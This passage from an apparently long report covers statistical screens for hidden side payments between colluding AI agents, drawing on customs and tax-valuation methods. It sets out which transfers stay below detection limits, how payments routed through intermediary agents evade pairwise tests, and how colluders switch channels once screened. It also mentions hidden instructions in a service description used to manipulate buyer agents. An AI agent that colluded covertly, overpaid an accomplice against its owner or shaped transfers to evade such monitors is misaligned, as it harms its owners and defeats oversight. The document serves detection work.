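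Most of these payments are tiny. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.5 cents over 30 days of x402 payments. If price noise is still 20%, the smallest detectable side payment over 400 trades of that size totals 96 cents. A pair would need almost 390,000 such trades to hide a $30 side payment.

A platform that finds no side payments should therefore report the smallest payment it could have reliably detected. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of agents in an experimental market, reports the equivalent figure for its own tests. In one of the harder settings, the typical error was 0.28 and the smallest detectable change was 0.38, so the test could not have reliably detected even a fall in error to zero. Finding no side payments between two agents that had traded only once or twice would be similarly uninformative.

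### Errors that do not average out

The formula leaves out the lasting differences between honest pairs that the previous section described. Suppose a pair's work is slightly better than the benchmark allows for, so its honest prices average 5% above the benchmark. After 306 trades, the smallest detectable markup is also 5%, so the test has a 90% chance of flagging this honest pair.

Hospital inspectors have the same problem when they compare death rates, because no adjustment for how ill the patients were is perfect. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, explain that inspectors who attribute all the variation between hospitals to chance will identify too many as outliers. One remedy is to add an allowance for lasting differences. If the benchmark errors of different pairs have a standard deviation of *τ*,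 the smallest detectable markup becomes

*δ* = (*z* for the false-positive rate + *z* for power) × √(*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*).

The table uses a *τ* of 5%. Its second column shows what happens to an honest pair with a 5% error if the platform makes no allowance, and the last two show how much harder the allowance makes it to detect a transfer.

| Trades | Chance of flagging the honest pair, no allowance | Smallest detectable markup, with allowance | Hidden total, with allowance ($) |
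|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 90% | 90 |
| 25 | 3.3% | 28% | 700 |
| 100 | 28% | 24% | 2,354 |
| 400 | 97% | 22% | 8,917 |

The smallest detectable markup never falls below 21.9%, however many trades there are. The total that can stay hidden therefore grows almost in proportion to the value of the trades, rather than with √*n*, and at 400 trades it is five times what the simple formula gives. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar floor in a real automated auction, where the spread among honest pairs of bidders limited what a screen could detect and more data did not lower that limit.

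Once a pair has a few dozen trades, improving the benchmark helps more than waiting for more trades. At 100 trades, halving *τ* to 2.5% lowers the smallest detectable markup from 24% to 14%. Waiting for another 300 trades lowers it only to 22%. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* similarly recommends, for disease rates, looking for missing explanatory factors first and widening the limits only as a last resort.

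Wider limits also make it easier to overinterpret a pass. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, found that units within the widened limits could still differ systematically. Likewise, a pair of agents that passes may trade at a regular markup too small for the test to distinguish from benchmark error.

### Related trades, large trades and extreme prices

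The square root in the formula comes from treating each trade as independent evidence. But trades made on the same afternoon, or under one standing agreement, may all be expensive for the same reason. Suppose a pair makes 100 trades in ten batches, and prices within a batch have a correlation of 0.5. If each batch has ten trades, the average is only as precise as one from 18 independent trades, and the smallest detectable markup rises from 8.7% to 20.5%. If one batch has 55 trades and the other nine have five each, the 100 trades are equivalent to only six independent ones, and the smallest detectable markup is 36%.

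An investigator who estimates the noise from only a few groups needs a larger multiplier than the normal distribution provides. With ten equal groups, the multiplier rises from 3.09 to 4.30. Uneven groups can raise it further, and *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) explains that groups of related observations in online marketplace experiments are often very uneven.

Trades of unequal value cause a similar loss when the investigator wants to estimate the amount of money transferred. Suppose a pair trades 99 jobs worth $100 each and one worth $9,900. A simple average of the percentage gaps gives the large job a weight of 1%, although it accounts for half the money. Weighting each gap by the value of the job corrects this, but the result then depends so heavily on one price that it is about as precise as an average from four equal trades. The smallest detectable transfer is $8,700 out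 of $19,800, compared with $1,731 for 100 equal jobs with the same total value.

Honest prices are also extreme more often than a normal distribution predicts, as the UN trade data showed. Suppose one honest trade in 100 appears in the log at $500, perhaps because someone typed an extra digit. A pair with 25 trades has a 22% chance of at least one such price. One such price raises the pair's average gap by 16 percentage points, which is more than the 12.4% limit. If the platform set that limit from ordinary prices alone, the false-positive rate would be about 19% instead of 0.1%.

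Testing the median gap instead of the average removes most of this problem. For normally distributed prices, this makes the smallest detectable markup about 25% larger, so over 25 trades it is 22% instead of 17.5%. But a large payment in one or two trades barely changes the median, so the platform should check extreme single prices separately, starting with whether the log is correct.

### Testing many pairs

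A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs. If every pair traded and all were honest, a test with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 500 pairs. If the platform also tested for under-invoicing, the number would double to about 1,000.

The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%, the platform would test each pair at a significance level of 0.05/499,500, or about one in ten million. This raises the first *z* value from 3.09 to 5.20.

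| Trades | Smallest detectable markup, 0.1% rate for each pair | Smallest detectable markup, 5% chance of any false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 130% |
| 25 | 17.5% | 26% |
| 100 | 8.7% | 13% |
| 400 | 4.4% | 6.5% |

The false-positive rate for each pair is 10,000 times lower, but the smallest detectable markup rises by only 48%, because the normal distribution falls off very quickly. The calculation is therefore sensitive to the exact shape of the distribution at a probability of one in ten million, where the platform has almost no honest pairs to check it against.

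Only pairs that trade need testing, so there are usually fewer tests than possible pairs. In Ling and colleagues' data, the 491,587 payers and 116,781 recipients could have formed more than 57 billion links, but they formed only 718,668. Testing each of those at a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 719 by chance. The platform could also leave out pairs with too few trades for a useful test, as long as it doesn't describe them as free of side payments.

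One advantage of having thousands of pairs is that the investigator can look at how the results are actually distributed, rather than having to trust the theoretical distribution of honest results, as with a single pair. Each pair's *z*-score is its average gap divided by the standard deviation of that average. If the assumptions hold, the scores of honest pairs should have a standard deviation of 1.

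In other fields, scores often don't follow the theoretical distribution. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) shows two sets of genetic tests, one with a central peak wider than the theory predicts and one with a narrower peak. The statistician Bradley Efron therefore proposed fitting a curve to the central peak, which he called the empirical null, and judging extreme scores against that curve. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* gives an example with a standard deviation of 1.58. If the scores of pairs of agents had the same spread, a limit of 3.09 would flag about 2.5% of honest pairs instead of 0.1%, or more than 12,000 of the 499,500. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) lists related tests and unobserved factors among the usual causes of such mismatches, and a market of agents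 could easily have both.

Estimating the spread of honest pairs' scores from the data works only if most pairs are honest. If many pairs make small side payments, their scores will also fall in the central peak, and the investigator will mistake them for ordinary variation. This is the same problem as the distorted benchmark, but with pairs instead of prices.

### Evidence that accumulates over time

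A platform will want to check each pair as its trades come in. It cannot simply repeat the same test after every trade, because each test gives an honest pair another chance to cross the limit, and with enough trades the pair eventually will.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method designed for continuous monitoring. *Debate*, an article on how to monitor surgeons, gives the basic rule:

*X*ₜ = max(0, *X*ₜ₋₁ + *m*ₜ).

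The test adds each trade's score to a running total, which is set to zero whenever it would fall below zero. A positive score suggests a problem, and a negative score doesn't. For detecting a 10% markup on $100 jobs, the score can be the price minus $105, the midpoint between the honest price and the marked-up price. If the first five prices are $112, $92, $115, $120 and $103, the scores are 7, −13, 10, 15 and −2, and the running total after each trade is 7, 0, 10, 25 and 23. On average, a 10% markup raises the total by $5 per trade, while honest prices lower it by $5 per trade until it reaches zero.

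By a standard approximation, setting the alarm level at about $354 gives one false alarm per 100,000 honest trades. The earlier test gives the same rate if the platform applies it to separate batches of 100 trades with a 0.1% false-positive rate. A pair with a 10% markup would set off the alarm after about 67 trades on average, by which time it would have transferred about $670.

The CUSUM helps most when a pair starts making side payments late. Suppose two agents trade honestly 300 times and then add 10% to the next 100 jobs. The average markup over all 400 trades is 2.5%, which the fixed test would catch 28% of the time. Because the CUSUM's running total can't fall below zero, the 300 honest trades don't offset the later markups, and the alarm would still sound about 67 trades after the markups begin, on average. The CUSUM does less well if the markup is far from the one it was designed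 for. With a $30 markup, this one would take about 15 trades, whereas a fixed test needs nine. A platform could run several CUSUMs with different settings, but each adds to the false alarms.

*E*-values are another way to accumulate evidence. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes them as non-negative numbers that average no more than 1 if nothing is wrong. The investigator turns each price into an *e*-value and multiplies the results. A simple *e*-value is the likelihood of the price with a 10% markup divided by its likelihood without one. A price of $100 gives 0.88 and a price of $130 gives 1.87. The investigator raises an alarm when the product reaches 1 divided by the false-positive rate, which is 1,000 for a rate of 0.1%. If every job cost $130, the alarm would come on the twelfth trade.

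For an honest pair, the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%, whereas the CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm. But honest trades shrink the product, which delays detection if the pair later starts adding a markup. After 300 honest trades, the product would typically be so close to zero that a pair that then began charging a 10% markup would need roughly another 355 trades to set off the alarm.

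*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) explains how to avoid this by starting a new product at every trade. The CUSUM corresponds to keeping the largest of these products, and a related method adds them up. With either method, a late change doesn't have to outweigh all the evidence from earlier honest trades, but the lifetime guarantee is lost. To monitor many pairs at once, the investigator calculates one such statistic for each pair and corrects for multiple tests across all pairs at each point in time.

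England has run a system like this for hospitals since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) describes its CUSUM charts, which cover 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts. Each chart has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a year, but with 16,470 charts, chance alone could produce up to 17 alerts a year. Over the three years of the study, up to 49 of the 255 alerts, or 19%, may have been due to chance. At the same rate, a system with one chart for every pair among 1,000 agents would produce about 500 false alerts a year.

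None of these methods corrects a bad benchmark. If a pair's honest prices average $105 and the benchmark is $100, the CUSUM no longer drifts down and the guarantee for *e*-values no longer holds. Both methods will eventually flag the pair, and longer monitoring makes this false alarm more likely.

### Payments through several agents

A transfer between two agents need not appear in the trades between them. Suppose A overpays five other agents by 6%, and each of them overpays B by 6%. The five agents end up roughly even, and value passes from A to B, although A and B never trade with each other. If each of the ten trading pairs has 25 jobs worth $100 each, B gains $750.

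At a 0.1% false-positive rate, a test of any one link has less than a 6% chance of detecting the markup. The chance of flagging at least one of the ten links is about 44%, and the investigator would then see only part of the arrangement. A single test on all 250 trades would detect the markup 95% of the time.

A first step is to test each agent's total across all its partners, which takes only 1,000 tests instead of the 499,500 needed to test every pair. B's total over its 125 sales would exceed the limit 60% of the time, but an honest seller whose work is better than average might exceed it too. The agents in the middle would pass, because their losses to B cancel their gains from A.

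The investigator doesn't know which agents to group, and there are about 8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose one payer, one recipient and five agents in between from a thousand. Correcting for that many tests raises the first *z* value to 9.3. Even so, a group test would need about 125 trades per link to detect the 6% markup, compared with 467 for tests of single pairs with the corresponding correction. Pooling reduces the number of trades needed per link by more than the larger correction increases it, at least if the normal distribution holds that far into its tail and the honest variation on different links is independent.

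A scan searches many possible groups for the most unusual one. *Detection of an anomalous cluster in a network* (2010) works out how strong a signal must be for a scan to find groups of different shapes. No computer could check every group one by one, but *Cluster detection in networks using percolation* (2011) studies a shortcut that discards every point below a modest threshold and looks for unusually large connected groups among the rest. The shortcut is close to the best possible method for finding paths, but not for compact blocks. To apply it to agents, an investigator could keep the links with an average gap above, say, 4% and look for chains in which the money flows in one direction.

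*Thresholds For Detecting An Anomalous Path From Noisy Environments* (2017) proves that, on a large regular grid with independent noise, tests can detect a path even if the average increase at each point is small compared with the noise. This depends on adding up the increases along a long path, and a payment through three or four agents gives an investigator far fewer to add up. An agent market is also less regular than a grid, because a few of its traders are very busy.

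Other records can narrow the search. Ling and colleagues grouped x402 wallets mainly by who had first funded them. The 112 most active wallets accounted for half of all payments, but after grouping, just three operators accounted for half. About 85% of payments stayed within a linked group or went from a wallet to itself. In the group of 337 wallets, a funder supplied the money, the wallets paid it to a central recipient, and the recipient sent 98% of it back to the funder. Each payment looked like an ordinary purchase, and the loop was visible only in the group as a whole.

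Ling and colleagues traced the money and did not compare prices with a benchmark, so their method would not find a $30 side payment within a $130 invoice. But an investigator could use the groups it finds to choose which trades to pool. If funding records reduced the possible groups to 1,000, the correction for multiple tests would require a *z* value of only 3.9 instead of 9.3, and the 6% markup would be detectable with about 30 trades per link. Shared funding does not prove collusion, because, as Ling and colleagues point out, a company that manages wallets for many customers may also fund them all from one account.

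## What a flagged price proves

A flag on the $130 invoice shows only that the price is unusual compared with a benchmark. To conclude that the extra $30 was a side payment, an investigator needs four premises:

1. The benchmark fits the item, so the job really was worth about $100.
2. The gap is larger than honest variation would produce.
3. Someone intended the price to be too high.
4. The extra money paid for cooperation.

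A price screen tests only how far a price is from the benchmark. It doesn't test whether the benchmark is correct, whether the gap was intentional, or what purpose it served. If the investigator is 80% sure of each of the four premises, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

### Rival explanations

The benchmark may be wrong for this item because of its quality. Ploum's *Conditions for applying the lowest acceptable price in customs valuation*, a lawyers' commentary, points out that textile importers whom customs suspects of undervaluation often deal in unpackaged, unbranded bulk goods that may really be cheap. Quality can also make an ordinary price suspicious. Nitsch's *Trade Misinvoicing in Developing Countries* (2017) cites a study of Madagascar's rice imports, whose declared price was close to the top of the range of world prices. Madagascar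 is so poor that the rice was probably of low quality, so a price within the normal range for rice was probably too high for it.

A translation usually stays on file, so months later a reviewer who doesn't know its price can still compare it with the $100 translations. Customs officers, by contrast, often can't examine goods that have already left the port.

A recording error can produce a gap of any size, so even an enormous gap does not rule one out. The investigator should check the records before considering anyone's motives.

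Even when the price gap is real, the buyer may not have intended it. It may have bargained badly, as weaker models did in several of the experiments described earlier. The buyer's actions before the deal can help show whether the gap was intended. A buyer that accepted $130 without asking anyone else may only have been careless, but carelessness is a less likely explanation if it already had an offer of $100 for the same work. Re-running the negotiation under different partner names would also test whether the gap was intended.

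The seller may also have manipulated the buyer, for instance by hiding instructions in its service description, as some businesses did in Microsoft's simulated market. In that case, only the seller intended the high price, so the $30 would be closer to theft than to a side payment.

An agent's intentions can also differ from its owner's. In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, charged Arya Motazedi, a gasoline trader at a large company, with trading against his employer 34 times to transfer its money to himself, according to The National Law Review. An AI agent that overpays an accomplice also transfers its owner's money for its own ends. Finding nothing suspicious in the owner's instructions therefore clears the owner, but the agent may still have overpaid on purpose.

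Even a deliberate transfer need not be a payment for cooperation. It could be a gift, if an owner has told an agent to be generous to a friend's business. It could also be a way to reduce tax or collect a subsidy. Nitsch describes importers who overstate their costs to lower their taxable profits, and two agents working for companies in the same group could do this by overpricing jobs. In the early 1980s, Turkish exporters inflated their invoices, or declared exports that never took place, to collect government incentives. Agents might inflate prices for the same reason on a platform that rewarded high sales.

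To rule out these motives, the investigator has to find a favour given in return for the money. In the contract example, B stayed out of the bidding so that A could charge the customer more. If B would have acted the same way without the $30, the money was a transfer but not a side payment.

### Choi's test on customs records

Researchers can use customs records to check how often flagged prices turn out to be offences. Choi (2019) did this in *Identifying trade mis-invoicing through customs data analysis*, using almost two million import declarations that an unnamed country received in 2016.

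Choi first sorted the imports into 9,086 groups by their 11-digit product codes and applied a price filter with quartile bounds. Choi then compared the country's import totals for each product and partner country with the exports that the partner reported. An import counted as suspected undervaluation if its price was abnormally low and the import total was below the partner's figure, and as suspected overvaluation if its price was abnormally high and the total was above that figure. Finally, Choi looked up which imports customs had inspected and made the importer pay a fine or more tax or duty on. The table calls these imports penalised.

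| Imports | Number | Penalised | Share penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 1,950,000 | about 88,000 | 4.5% |
| Physically inspected | 532,127 | 66,463 | 12% |
| Flagged as undervalued | 34,975 | 6,412 | 18% |
| Flagged as undervalued and physically inspected | 16,462 | 5,963 | 36% |
| Flagged as overvalued | 92,232 | 1,287 | 1% |
| Flagged as overvalued and physically inspected | 12,421 | 586 | 5% |

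Customs had penalised flagged undervalued imports four times as often as imports in general. But the flags covered only 7% of the imports customs had penalised, so the method would be a poor substitute for other checks.

Choi's price filter labelled only 9% of imports as too cheap and 7% as too expensive, whereas a plain quartile filter would label a quarter as too cheap and a quarter as too expensive. The data gave both a quantity and a weight for each import, and according to a footnote, Choi flagged an import only if its price per unit and its price per kilogram were both outside their normal ranges. If the two prices were unrelated, 6.25% of imports would fail both tests on each side. The results therefore come from a much stricter filter than the usual one, and a plain quartile filter might have had a lower success rate.

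Choi reasoned that an import is more suspicious if both methods agree. However, they agreed about as often as they would have by chance. The partner records suggested undervaluation for 20% of all imports and for 20% of those the price filter flagged as too cheap. If both methods were detecting the same fraud, they should have agreed more often, though perhaps only slightly if fraud was rare. Choi does not report how often customs penalised imports flagged only by the price filter, so it is unclear how much of the 18% is due to prices.

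### Offences that customs did not look for

Choi could count an offence only if customs had found it, and customs did not inspect imports at random. Using its own risk analysis, customs selected 27% of all imports for physical inspection, but 47% of those that Choi's method flagged as undervalued. Flagged imports would therefore have had a higher penalty rate even if the flags contained no information.

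Customs penalised 12.5% of the imports it physically inspected and about 1.5% of the rest. At those rates, about 6.7% of flagged imports would have been penalised (0.47 × 12.5% + 0.53 × 1.5%). More frequent inspection therefore explains the increase from 4.5% to 6.7%, but not the further increase to 18%. Comparing only physically inspected imports removes most of the effect of inspection frequency. Among these, the penalty rate was 36% for flagged imports and 12% overall.

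Even this comparison is limited, because Choi's data show that an importer had to pay but not why. Some of the penalties may have been for other offences, such as a wrong product code. Inspectors may also have judged some imports undervalued because similar goods cost more. In those cases, the penalty would rest on the same evidence as the flag, so it would not confirm that the flag was right.

The overvaluation flags did worse than picking imports at random, since customs had penalised only 1% of the flagged imports. Choi suggests that this may be because customs gave overvaluation little attention, rather than because the method failed. Customs physically inspected only 13% of these imports, half the usual rate. It also had little reason to look for inflated prices, because importers who overstate a price usually pay more duty. The data can't show whether the flags were wrong or customs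 ignored real overvaluation.

This gap matters for AI agents, because the $130 invoice is an over-invoiced trade. The favourable customs evidence concerns prices that are too low.

Choi also tried to make the product groups more uniform, using a clustering algorithm to divide each product code into three groups of similar imports based on unit price, price per kilogram and distance from the exporting country. The number of imports flagged as undervalued fell from 34,975 to 26,924, but the share of flagged imports that were penalised also fell, from 18% to 16%. Among those physically inspected, it fell from 36% to 32%. The new groups did better for only 469 product codes. Choi attributes the poor results to using the same three features and the same number of groups for every product.

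Using price to form the groups may also have hidden some fraud. If an importer declares expensive shoes at the price of cheap ones, the algorithm will probably put them with the cheap shoes, where their price looks normal. A platform should group agents' jobs by features such as length, subject and deadline, but not by price.

### Nitsch's critique

The economist Volker Nitsch doubts that anyone can measure misinvoicing reliably from trade data, and he concludes that estimates of it are largely a matter of faith. The limits of a price filter are arbitrary, and an analyst who narrows them automatically finds more misinvoicing. The filter also misses false quantities. A trader may have any of several motives for a false declaration, so Nitsch objects to treating misinvoicing in general as a sign that people are secretly moving money abroad. Published estimates also disagree widely. For 2010,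 one source put the outflow from the whole of Africa at $40 billion, while another put it at $55 billion for sub-Saharan Africa alone.

The usual reply is that customs officers use a filter to decide which cases to audit, not to measure fraud. Choi recommends the method only for assessing risk, alongside other indicators such as a trader's compliance record. The WCO's *Guidelines on the development and use of a national database* warn that a difference from past prices is not by itself a reliable sign that a declared value is false, because large price falls are normal in trade.

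Ranking trades by how extreme their prices are addresses the objection that the limits are arbitrary. Widening the limits flags fewer trades but doesn't change which price is the most extreme. An auditor with time for 20 cases can start at the top of the list and doesn't need a limit.

The order of the list still depends on how the auditor measures the gap. Choi ranks cases by the amount of money outside the bounds. In the earlier example of ten translation orders, that would put the honest bulk order first, at $120, and the invoice with the side payment second, at $22. Ranking by percentage distance from the $100 median would reverse the two, because the invoice was for $130 and the bulk order was priced at $82 per document.

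Nitsch's other objections still apply when trades are ranked. A trade with a false quantity still has a normal unit price, so it will rank near the bottom. The trades at the top may also reflect tax planning more often than side payments.

### Rare payments and false positives

The usefulness of a flag depends on how common side payments are. Suppose 0.1% of 100,000 trades between agents contain one. A screen with 80% power flags 80 of these 100 trades. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest trades. Precision, the share of flagged trades that turn out to be illicit, is then 80/1,079, or 7%. In general,

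precision = (*π* × power) / (*π* × power + (1 − *π*) × false-positive rate),

where *π* is the share of all trades that are illicit.

| Illicit trades | Power | False-positive rate | Illicit trades flagged | Honest trades flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 1% | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 53% | 0.1% | 53 | 100 | 35% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 1% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

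The second row shows the same screen with a stricter limit. If prices follow a normal distribution, reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% lowers the power from 80% to 53%. The platform misses 27 more side payments but has about 900 fewer honest trades to investigate.

A precision of 7% may be good enough for choosing which trades to audit. An auditor who checked flagged trades would find one side payment in every 13 or 14, compared with one in every 1,000 if they picked trades at random. But 7% is too low for automatic penalties, because a platform that cancelled every flagged trade would cancel 12 honest trades for each corrupt one.

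These figures are also for a better screen than the one Choi tested. A flag's strength can be measured by how much it multiplies the odds that a trade is illicit, which are the probability that it is illicit divided by the probability that it is honest. The screen in the first row multiplies the odds by 80, which is its power divided by its false-positive rate. Among physically inspected imports, Choi's flag raised the probability of a penalty from 12.5% to 36%, which multiplies the odds by only about four. In a market where 0.1% of trades were illicit, a flag of that strength would have a precision of 0.4%.

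Nobody knows what share of trades between AI agents hide side payments, but a platform could estimate it by auditing a random sample of trades as thoroughly as the flagged ones. Random sampling would also avoid the problem with Choi's penalties. The sample would have to be large. If an audit of 200 random trades found no side payments, the true share could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 audited trades with no side payments.

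### What tax authorities do with an unusual price

When companies in the same group trade with each other, tax authorities can replace an unusual price without showing why the companies chose it. US regulations let officials reallocate income between companies under common control if one of them has not reported its true taxable income. Intent to evade or avoid tax is not a prerequisite, according to a heading in the Code of Federal Regulations (*26 CFR 1.482-0*).

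TPguidelines' *§ 1.482-5(e) Example 3* reproduces an official example in which a US subsidiary lost an average of $10,000 a year from 1995 to 1997. This average was outside the interquartile range of profits at comparable independent distributors. The tax official therefore considered an adjustment for 1997 and compared the subsidiary's profit that year with the independent firms' median.

International guidance is similar. Under the OECD's *TPG2022 Chapter III paragraph 3.61* (2022), a company can argue that the tax authority has the wrong range. If the company can't establish this, the authority must choose a point within the range to adjust the result to. The OECD's *TPG2022 Chapter III paragraph 3.62* (2022) accepts that any point may be acceptable if all the comparisons are equally reliable, but suggests the median or an average if the comparisons still have flaws. The UK tax authority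 adjusts to the median, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK Joins the ‘Median Club’ With Its Transfer Pricing Adjustments* (2025).

In the example of the ten translation orders, the interquartile range runs from $94 to $108, and the median is $100. If the buyer and seller of the $130 job belonged to the same group, a tax authority could treat the price as $108 or $100. The choice would change the seller's taxable income by $8, but neither figure would imply that anyone had cheated. A tax adjustment therefore gives an investigator another estimate to check the benchmark and the gap against, but it is not evidence of a side payment.

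### Limits on reference prices in customs law

Customs law starts from the price the importer actually paid, not from a benchmark. Under the international agreement on customs valuation, officers cannot reject a price merely because the buyer and seller are related. They have to examine the sale and accept the price if the relationship did not affect it.

A low price is not enough reason to reject a declared value either. The committee that interprets the agreement adopted an opinion on this in 1981, according to the WCO's *List of instruments of the Customs Valuation Technical Committee*. Under that opinion, as Ibáñez Marsilla quotes it in *EURO 2004*, officers should not reject a price for the "mere fact" that it is below the market price for identical goods. They can still question whether the declaration is true. Freight News reports that the same principle covers flash sales, so customs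 bases its valuation on the discounted price.

The WCO's database guidelines also forbid officers to use stored prices as minimum values or as substitutes for the declared price. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) complains that a growing number of countries nevertheless set reference or minimum prices from databases meant for risk assessment, which delays honest traders and adds to their costs.

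### European rulings on statistical thresholds

Courts in the European Union have allowed customs authorities to rely on statistics, within limits. The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 16 June 2016* (2016) concerned a Hungarian company that had imported cotton oven gloves and microfibre floor cloths from China. The invoice matched the company's accounts and bank records, but the declared price of some goods was more than 50% below the average for comparable imports. When customs asked for an explanation, the company replied only that it had paid the amount on the invoice. Customs then revalued the goods using the prices of similar imports and charged about €194 more in duty and tax. The company challenged this in court, attributing the low price to its good business relations.

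The court held that a gap of this size appeared enough to justify the doubts, even though nobody disputed that the invoice was genuine. Customs could use the prices of similar goods because it had given the importer a reasonable opportunity to respond. The court did not find that the company had committed fraud. In effect, the importer had to explain the low price or pay slightly more tax.

In January 2026, the same court ruled on a cruder benchmark in two Greek cases, Keladis I and II. Greek customs had uncovered what it considered an organised scheme to undervalue textiles from Turkey. By then it could no longer inspect the goods, and the invoices described them only in general terms. It therefore used a "lowest acceptable price", which is half the EU's average import price for goods in the same tariff category, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). If the average was €10, an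 importer who had declared €3 would pay tax on €5. The threshold left importers a large margin, but it took no account of what the particular goods were like.

According to the CJEU's *Case law digest* (2026), customs may use such a threshold only as a last resort, and only if the importer has a chance to justify the lower price. Officials must also explain why they rejected the other methods and give the data behind their calculation. The comparison should use imports from about the same time, normally within 90 days. Baker McKenzie reports that the court nevertheless accepted data covering 48 months in these cases because of the need to protect tax revenue.

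Customs records from the exporting country sometimes provide a better benchmark than a category average, because they describe the actual item. In March 2026, the EU's General Court ruled on a used vehicle that an importer had brought from Canada to Bulgaria. According to another Baker McKenzie post (2026), the court confirmed that EU customs may use export prices supplied by another country's customs authorities when the usual valuation methods fail.

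A platform could use the same procedure for agents. It would tell the owner which trade it had flagged and what benchmark it had used, then ask for evidence such as competing quotes or the finished work. A vague answer, or none, might justify a closer audit or a limit on trades between the two agents, but not an accusation of collusion, because even the Hungarian importer may really have had good business relations.

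### Gaps specific to one pair

To accuse two agents of collusion, an investigator needs evidence that rival explanations would not also predict. One example is a price gap that always favours the same side and appears only when those two agents trade with each other. If honest gaps were equally likely to favour either side, the chance of ten trades all favouring the same side would be 1 in 512. But a skilled seller or a careless buyer could easily produce the same pattern, so the investigator also has to look at the two agents' trades with others.

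Suppose A pays B 30% above the benchmark on average. A also overpays other sellers by 4%, and B's other customers overpay by 6%. If these tendencies simply add up, they explain 10 percentage points, and the remaining 20 are specific to the pair:

pair-specific gap = A's gap with B − A's gap with other sellers − B's gap with other buyers.

The extra comparisons add little noise if both agents have many other partners. With price noise of 20%, the average gap over 25 trades between A and B has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If each agent also has 100 trades with others, the standard error of the pair-specific gap is 4.9 points, so a gap of 20 points is still about four standard errors from zero.

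This comparison removes the effects of A's general carelessness and B's generally better work, but not the effects of honest factors specific to their relationship. For example, B might know A's technical vocabulary and so do better work for A than for anyone else.

### Payments that follow a favour

Timing can connect a payment to what it bought. Suppose A has bought 50 jobs from B, and five of them each came in the week after B withdrew from a contract that A then won. If prices were unrelated to the withdrawals, there would be about a 0.5% chance that at least three of those five jobs were among the five most expensive of the 50.

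A benchmark error that is the same for all 50 jobs can't explain such a pattern. B's work may be worth 10% more than the benchmark allows, but then it should be worth 10% more every week. Before looking at the prices, the investigator has to decide what counts as a favour and how soon a payment should follow. Otherwise it is easy to find some event to call a favour shortly before almost any expensive trade.

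A flagged price may still have an honest explanation. When A wins a contract, it may suddenly need extra help and pay more for fast work. If urgency explains the price, A should also have paid other sellers more in the same weeks. If only B's prices rose, urgency is a less likely reason.

Evidence of this kind can make a screen much more precise. Suppose a flagged pair has a 7% chance of being corrupt, and the timing pattern appears in 60% of corrupt pairs and 0.5% of honest ones. Finding the pattern multiplies the odds of corruption by 120, which raises the probability to about 90%. This calculation assumes that no honest cause produces both the high prices and the timing. Urgent work could produce both, so the investigator should rule it out before multiplying the odds.

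### Round trips and money passes

Two agents can also trade the same item back and forth. Suppose A buys an hour of computing time from B for $130 and sells an identical hour back to B a minute later for $100. Both agents have what they started with, except that $30 has moved from A to B. The investigator doesn't need to know what the hour was worth, because A gave back the same thing it bought. The two trades only have to be close enough in time that the market price could not have moved by $30 in between.

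Futures traders call this a money pass. Typically, according to Finance Magnates, one trader deliberately loses money by overpaying for contracts and then selling them to the other trader for less. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Illinois Orders Matthew J. Marcus and His California Company* (2016) reports a case from early 2014, when Marcus controlled his company's trading account and had the login details for a Canadian law firm's. Over seven trading days, he made 1,248 prearranged trades that moved $390,000 from the law firm to his company, an average of about $312 per trade.

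The trading records contained several signs besides price. The two accounts traded almost exclusively with each other. Marcus placed matching orders at nearly the same moment, in eight products with so few other traders that a stranger was unlikely to take either order. When he opened and closed a position, the law firm nearly always lost and his company nearly always gained. The settlement required Marcus and his company to pay a $250,000 penalty and banned him from trading for five years.

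US futures law makes such cases easier to prove because it prohibits "fictitious sales". In an order against another trading firm, the CFTC explains that the term includes prearranged trades, so the regulator has to show that the parties arranged the trades, but not what the money was for. Finance Magnates notes that the court in the Marcus case did not say why the money had moved. A platform could likewise ban agents from buying an item from each other and immediately selling it back at a different price, and enforce the ban without proving that anyone had paid for a favour.

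Round trips do not prove that the losing side agreed to pay. The CFTC describes at least 45 unauthorised round-trip trades that cost a customer more than $100,000, all between accounts that a trader named Miller controlled. In a companion order, the CFTC found that Miller had made the customer trade against accounts belonging to Miller's family, at prices that favoured the family. The customer consistently lost money, just as the law firm did, but was the victim of a fraud. If one AI agent keeps losing money to another through round trips, the investigator should check who controlled the losing agent before treating its owner as a party to the scheme.

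## When traders respond to the screen

The earlier calculations assume that colluding agents behave as they did before anyone checked their prices. Once they know about the screen, they can pay each other another way, while honest traders produce as many flags as before. In the earlier example of 100,000 trades, the screen flagged 80 trades with side payments and 999 honest ones, a precision of 7%. If the agents make three-quarters of those 80 payments another way, the screen flags 20 and the same 999, and its precision falls to 2%. The auditors find fewer side payments, but they cannot tell whether the agents have stopped or only changed their method. The best evidence on how traders respond comes from customs reforms.

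### Closer inspection in the Philippines

In 1990, the Philippines made one way of avoiding import duty much harder but left another open. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) used shipment records from November 1989 to February 1992 to study how importers responded.

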